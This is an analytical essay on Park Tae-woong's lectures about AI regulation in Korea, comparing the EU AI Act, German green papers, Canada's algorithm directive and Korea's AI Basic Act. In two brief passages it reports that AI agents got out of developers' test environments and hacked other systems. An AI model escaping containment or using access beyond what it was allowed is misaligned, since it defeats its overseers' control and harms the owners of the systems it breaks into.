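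According to recur, Park also discusses the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European rules to spread abroad. This happens partly because companies may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for each country, and partly because other legislatures copy the law. 林 (2025), in *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, expects the EU's AI Act to have a strong influence outside Europe. Korea's law supports this expectation. It was the second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*. But 郭 points out that other countries remain wary of such laws, and that critics think the Act may suit the technology poorly.

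In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay to the Act. The EU amended it a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. The duties for high-risk systems include checking training data for bias, so the part of the Act that best answers Park's worry about discrimination does not yet apply.

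The rules for general-purpose models do apply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

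### Who gains from AI?

The EBS panel talked much more about inequality than about law. One speaker recalled that industrial change had led to new labour laws because employers exploited workers, and said AI might call for something similar. A bleaker comparison was with the cow, which became food when the tractor replaced it in the fields. The argument was that if AI doubles what a farm or an office can produce, society has to decide how to share the increase. The panel also worried that dependence on technology could create a new kind of poverty among people without the access or skills to use it.

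Video Highlight also records the claim, again without naming the speaker, that AI makes average developers moderately more efficient while top developers improve exponentially. Several of the best studies available in 2025 found the reverse. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Beginners gained most, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who gained little themselves. Experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company also found larger gains among the less experienced.

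Top developers did even worse in a trial that METR published in July 2025. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software they knew well and let them use AI on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

Newer evidence supports the EBS claim better. Daniotti and colleagues' *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analysed some 30 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. Beginners used AI more, but only experienced programmers produced measurably more with it. METR repeated its trial with newer tools and estimated in February 2026 that returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, though the result was very uncertain, partly because many programmers refused to work without it. The change makes sense if early tools mostly supplied knowledge that beginners lacked, while newer ones write whole programs that somebody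 has to specify and check. But the average increase on GitHub was under 4%, and none of these studies shows anything like exponential improvement.

Productivity studies also leave out people who never get hired. In October 2025 the Bank of Korea reported that people under 30 held 211,000 fewer jobs than three years earlier, with almost all of the decline in the industries most exposed to AI. Jobs held by people in their fifties rose by 209,000. Korea's young population is shrinking and AI is only one possible cause, but the pattern fits the panel's fear of a gap between people who already have skills and those who need a first job to acquire them.

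### Extinction and loss of control

Park says far more about the harms AI already causes than about the possibility that it could escape human control or kill everyone. Of the nine headings in the fourth lecture of the September 2024 book, only "Don't Look Up?" clearly hints at extinction. The heading refers to a 2021 film in which people ignore an approaching comet, a comparison the physicist Max Tegmark also used in 2023 to warn about superintelligent AI. In the passage on the proposed pause in AI development, Park mentions the signatories' fear that development was spiralling out of control, but he dwells on poor planning and unelected leaders. The signatories had also asked whether people should build minds that might eventually replace them.

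Park's emphasis was much the same in 2025. In March, the EBS panel discussed machines overtaking human intelligence by 2030, but Video Highlight's summary of the programme does not mention extinction. Asia Business Daily's notice of the July lecture in Jangseong, titled "AI Era: Challenges and Responses", does not mention it either. The additions to the 2026 edition that 김 highlighted for ZDNet Korea mostly concern Korean policy, and no known statement by Park from that year gives extinction more weight.

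There is a good case for this emphasis, since a lecturer can show an audience a biased hiring program and a citizen can ask a politician to act on it. But Park relies on Hinton and Russell to argue that regulation is urgent, and both worry most about losing control of AI. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%. He still compares AI to a fast car without a steering wheel (Okic, 2026, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*). Park's audience hears the two scientists' conclusion but little of their main reason for it. That reason has also become less speculative since the book appeared, now that AI agents have broken out of their developers' tests and into other people's computers.

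## What the lectures ask of the Korean government

Park wants Korea to regulate AI by law, but only after the country has discussed the issues the law should address. The fifth lecture of the 2025 book begins with how Germany holds such discussions, and the sixth adds demands about government algorithms, computing power and universities.

### Thirty questions from Berlin

Germany has published green papers on many subjects. Park probably means the one on "Work 4.0", in which the labour ministry asked how digital technology would change jobs. It grew out of Industrie 4.0, a government project for factories whose machines largely run themselves. According to the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, interest in these factories led people to ask what would happen to the workers. On 22 April 2015 the ministry published 30 questions and a timetable for answering them.

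BMAS's *White Paper Work 4.0*, a page by the ministry itself, gives examples of the questions it discussed with employers, unions, academics and members of the public, including whether people would go back to university or learn a new occupation at 50, and whether machines were taking work away or making room for new jobs. At the German trade union confederation's congress on digitalisation that November, its president, Reiner Hoffmann, said the technology could bring growth and better work but also warned of its risks, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life. The white paper, with the ministry's answers, came out on 28 November 2016, according to JCM's *ドイツにおける"労働4・0"ホワイト・ペーパー* (2017), a talk in a Japanese metalworkers' union magazine. That was about a month ahead of the deadline.

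Some of the answers became law. The white paper called for more support for retraining, and since 2019 German employees whose jobs technology may replace have been able to get public money for it. A proposed trial of looser limits on working hours did not go ahead because, even after 19 months of discussion, employers wanted more flexibility than the unions would accept.

The case for starting with questions rather than a draft law is that a draft has already settled most of them. People who comment on a draft can ask for a different clause, but they can rarely get the government to reconsider which problem to solve. According to recur, Park also warns that Korea could fall behind other countries without public discussion.

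The obvious difficulty is how fast AI is advancing. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the tasks that AI can complete would become about forty times longer in the 19 months that Germany took. The European Commission published a white paper on AI for consultation in February 2020, received more than 1,200 responses and proposed a law in April 2021, but ChatGPT still surprised legislators.

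However, questions go out of date more slowly than answers. For example, it was worth asking in 2015 who should be responsible when a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, and it still is. Korea could also produce a green paper much faster than Germany did. The main drawback of a green paper is delay, so Park's proposal works best if the government sets a short deadline and keeps to it.

### What Korea does instead

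Korean governments usually consult on a text they have already written. A ministry that drafts a bill normally has to publish it for at least 40 days, but by then it has chosen the approach. Members of the National Assembly can also introduce bills. Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations* reports that members proposed 492 bills to regulate the internet industry in the four years from June 2020. About eight in ten lapsed when the term ended.

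The figures come from an industry association that wants less regulation, but they also support Park's argument. Legislators would probably have needed far fewer bills if they had agreed on what was wrong with the internet before proposing remedies. The association published the figures in what it called a white paper, a term that in Korea often means a record of the past year, with no green paper before it.

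The government's AI plan of February 2026, 대한민국 인공지능행동계획 ("Korea AI Action Plan"), is a more recent test. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, began work on 8 September 2025. That day it set out three policy pillars and twelve strategy areas meant to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Over the next three months it held about 100 meetings, including an overnight debate, and it had a draft of the plan by November.

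The committee held a lot of discussion in a short time, but it had already fixed its goal of reaching third place, whereas Germany's labour ministry had asked whether the working world of the future would be better. The committee published its draft for comment for about three weeks over the new year, and creators' associations objected to a proposal to let developers train AI on copyrighted work first and pay for it later. A green paper would have let the committee hear those objections before it committed itself.

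In June 2026, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, published an interview titled *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*. It raises a similar concern about whether citizens and workers have any real say in a government policy built around speed and competitiveness.

The Korean government has consulted citizens before making a major decision. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in, who had promised to stop building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, left the decision to a panel of citizens. After about three months of study and debate, 59.5% of the 471 participants voted to finish the reactors, and Moon accepted the result. That was a yes-or-no question about a project already under way, which is easier to put to a panel than the future of AI. But the example makes it hard to argue that Korean politics is too hurried or too divided for Park's proposal.

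### A society that does not define

Librairie Coréenne translates one heading in the sixth lecture as "A society that does not define justice". This is probably a mistranslation. The Korean word *jeongui* (정의) can mean "justice" or "definition", and Park is almost certainly describing a society that does not define things, which would fit the argument of his 2021 book.

A country that is catching up can adopt definitions from other countries. If Germany has decided what a modern factory is, a Korean ministry can set a target for building them. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the phrase Park complained about on EBS, shows how this can go wrong. Korea had a presidential committee for it, though people used the phrase for anything from robots to online banking. A ministry can easily spend money under such a vague heading but will struggle to tell afterwards whether the policy worked.

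Park's argument is stronger for AI policy than for industry. Copying served Korea very well for decades. Samsung entered the memory chip business long after American and Japanese companies and overtook them. But a chipmaker that copies a leader knows what a better chip is, while nobody has yet shown what a good AI law looks like, and the EU postponed parts of its own.

### Canada's rules for government algorithms

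Park asks what the Canadian government is doing. Its best-known measure is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. Before a federal department uses software to make or help make a decision about someone, officials must complete a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The score puts the system on one of four levels. At the lowest level, a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. At the top two, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the questionnaire results, tell people about the use of automation and give them a way to challenge the decision.

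Governments are a sensible place to start because people who distrust a bank's software can switch banks, but they can't choose another tax office. Korea had a warning in October 2021, when it emerged that the justice ministry had given private companies about 170 million facial images of travellers, without their consent, to develop a recognition system for airports. A Canadian-style questionnaire would have required officials to describe the data and its source before the system went into use.

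Since March 2024, Korean privacy law has let people demand an explanation of a decision made entirely by a machine and, in some cases, refuse the decision. This helps people who have already received a bad decision and know that a machine made it. Canada's rules are meant to catch bad decisions earlier.

However, they depend on officials following them. In 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden counted 303 uses of AI across the Canadian government, but departments had published only about twenty assessments. Many of the 303 did not need one because they did not make decisions about people, but the gap is still large. Korea would need someone outside the department to check that officials comply.

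The demand has become more pressing since the book came out. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, part of a review of digital government in Korea, lists guardrails and the involvement of affected people among what Korea needs to lead in public-sector AI. *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*, by the Electronic Times reporter 박 (2026), reports that in September 2026 the strategy committee's vice-chairman, Ha Jung-woo, promised quick results that people would notice in areas such as complaint handling and taxes. Tax decisions are the kind that Canada's directive covers.

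### Computers and universities

Park's American example is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models that their universities could not afford. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers submit project proposals, and successful applicants get time on government supercomputers or commercial cloud services. Park's interest in the programme follows from his worry about monopoly. If only a few companies can afford to train large models, only their staff can study how such models go wrong.

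The pilot still relies partly on donations from those companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. A Korean version would need more public money to be more independent.

The Korean government agreed about the shortage. In February 2025 the strategy committee's predecessor, 국가인공지능위원회, considered its plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). The plan called the country's computing resources far too small for developing high-performance models, put Korean models more than a year behind American ones, and noted a lack of top researchers. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Korea with more than 260,000 chips, up to 50,000 of them for the government and most of the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

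That meets much of the demand for computing power, but Park's model is about who gets to use it. A chip in a Hyundai factory doesn't help a linguist in Jeonju who wants to test a chatbot for bias. *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026) cites an industry source who said that, by August 2026, the number of chips mattered less than how fast the government could get AI into industry and public services. Researchers who want to find faults in those services may have to wait for computing power.

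More chips will not help much without people who know how to use them. Park writes that fewer than half of Korean universities have even one department of basic science, and that talented students assume they will go abroad for a doctorate. Universities in the United States, Germany and Britain attract them "like magnets". He warns that Korea could become a developing country again unless the government changes its science policy and gives up the attitude of a latecomer.

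Park was writing in the year the government made an unusually deep cut to its research budget, from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion (about $19 billion) in 2024. The government has since reversed the cut, and the 2026 budget was a record. This does not resolve Park's complaint, because a closed physics department cannot be rebuilt in a year, even if the money returns that quickly.

DeepSeek is good evidence for his view of universities. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind the company's main papers had never left China to study or work. But DeepSeek also built on methods that others had published, so a country can invest in its own scientists and still learn a great deal by following work done elsewhere.

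### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, with 260 votes in favour and one against. The vote came less than two weeks after the Assembly impeached the president for declaring martial law. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

Much of the law promotes the industry. It also requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label what the AI produces, with clearer labels for realistic fakes. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage the risks, explain the results as far as they can and keep a person in charge. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce safety risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

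The Korea Internet Corporations Association, whose members include Naver, Kakao, Google Korea and Meta, had asked for a longer delay. On 23 April 2025 its chairman, Sungho Park, called for a three-year postponement. Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party legislator, had just introduced a bill to postpone the Act's regulatory duties by three years.

Sungho Park's main example was labelling. He said a ten-second disclaimer could ruin a short voice clip, and that deepfakes were a poor reason to label everything AI makes. He wanted exceptions and a narrower scope. But he also told Asia Business Daily that he was unsure postponement alone was the best solution, and that he needed to see the draft enforcement rules before judging. His caution was sensible, because the eventual rules allowed invisible, machine-readable marks for much AI-made content. Smaller companies had a stronger case for delay, since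 98% of the 101 AI start-ups surveyed in late 2025 said they had no system ready for complying with the Act.

Civil-society groups, including the progressive lawyers' association Minbyun and the digital rights group Jinbonet, thought the Act far too weak. It bans no uses of AI, whereas the EU bans several, and it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. Their strongest objection is that the Act counts a hospital that buys a diagnostic program as a "user", so most of the duties fall on the company that supplies it. The patient is an "affected person" with few rights under the Act. The same applies to a job applicant whom an employer screens with bought-in software. The groups have the stronger argument here, because the hospital or employer decides how much to trust the program and deals directly with the patient or applicant.

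Park Tae-woong has made no known public statement on the Act, and the 2025 edition appeared three months before it passed. His arguments do not place him clearly on either side. He distrusts voluntary promises, which counts against leaving companies without binding duties until 2029. But he also wants public discussion first, and a rushed merger of 19 bills falls well short of that. A postponement would suit his method only if the government used the three years to ask the public what the law should do, but the industry was asking for exemptions.

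Sungho Park and Park Tae-woong both said that Korea had followed advanced countries until now and should start to lead. For Sungho Park that meant fewer rules, although he also suggested watching what Europe did, which is closer to the latecomer's habit that Park Tae-woong wants to end.

장 quotes an industry source who says the Act needs follow-up legislation and revised rules for particular industries, so the argument is likely to continue. Those changes would be a natural subject for a first green paper on AI.

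### Are the proposals too vague?

recur admired the policy chapters but thought the proposals might be somewhat lacking in detail. This is fair to the passage on universities. Park describes the shortage there and warns where it may lead, but does not say how many departments Korea should restore, what they would cost or how to persuade students to choose physics over medicine.

This criticism is less fair to the rest. Germany's questions, Canada's directive and the American research programme are all public, so Korean officials could start adapting them now. The 2026 edition's additions cover procurement and schools, which the government controls directly. A green paper is meant to leave the answers open, and if Park supplied a finished AI law, he would be doing what he criticises the government for.

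A harder problem is that Park tells Korea to stop copying the leading countries and then recommends what three of them do. He can defend the German example, because a green paper is a way of reaching answers and Korea would still have to find its own. But the Canadian and American models are answers those governments reached for themselves, so by Park's own standard Korea should discuss whether it has the same problems before it adopts either model.
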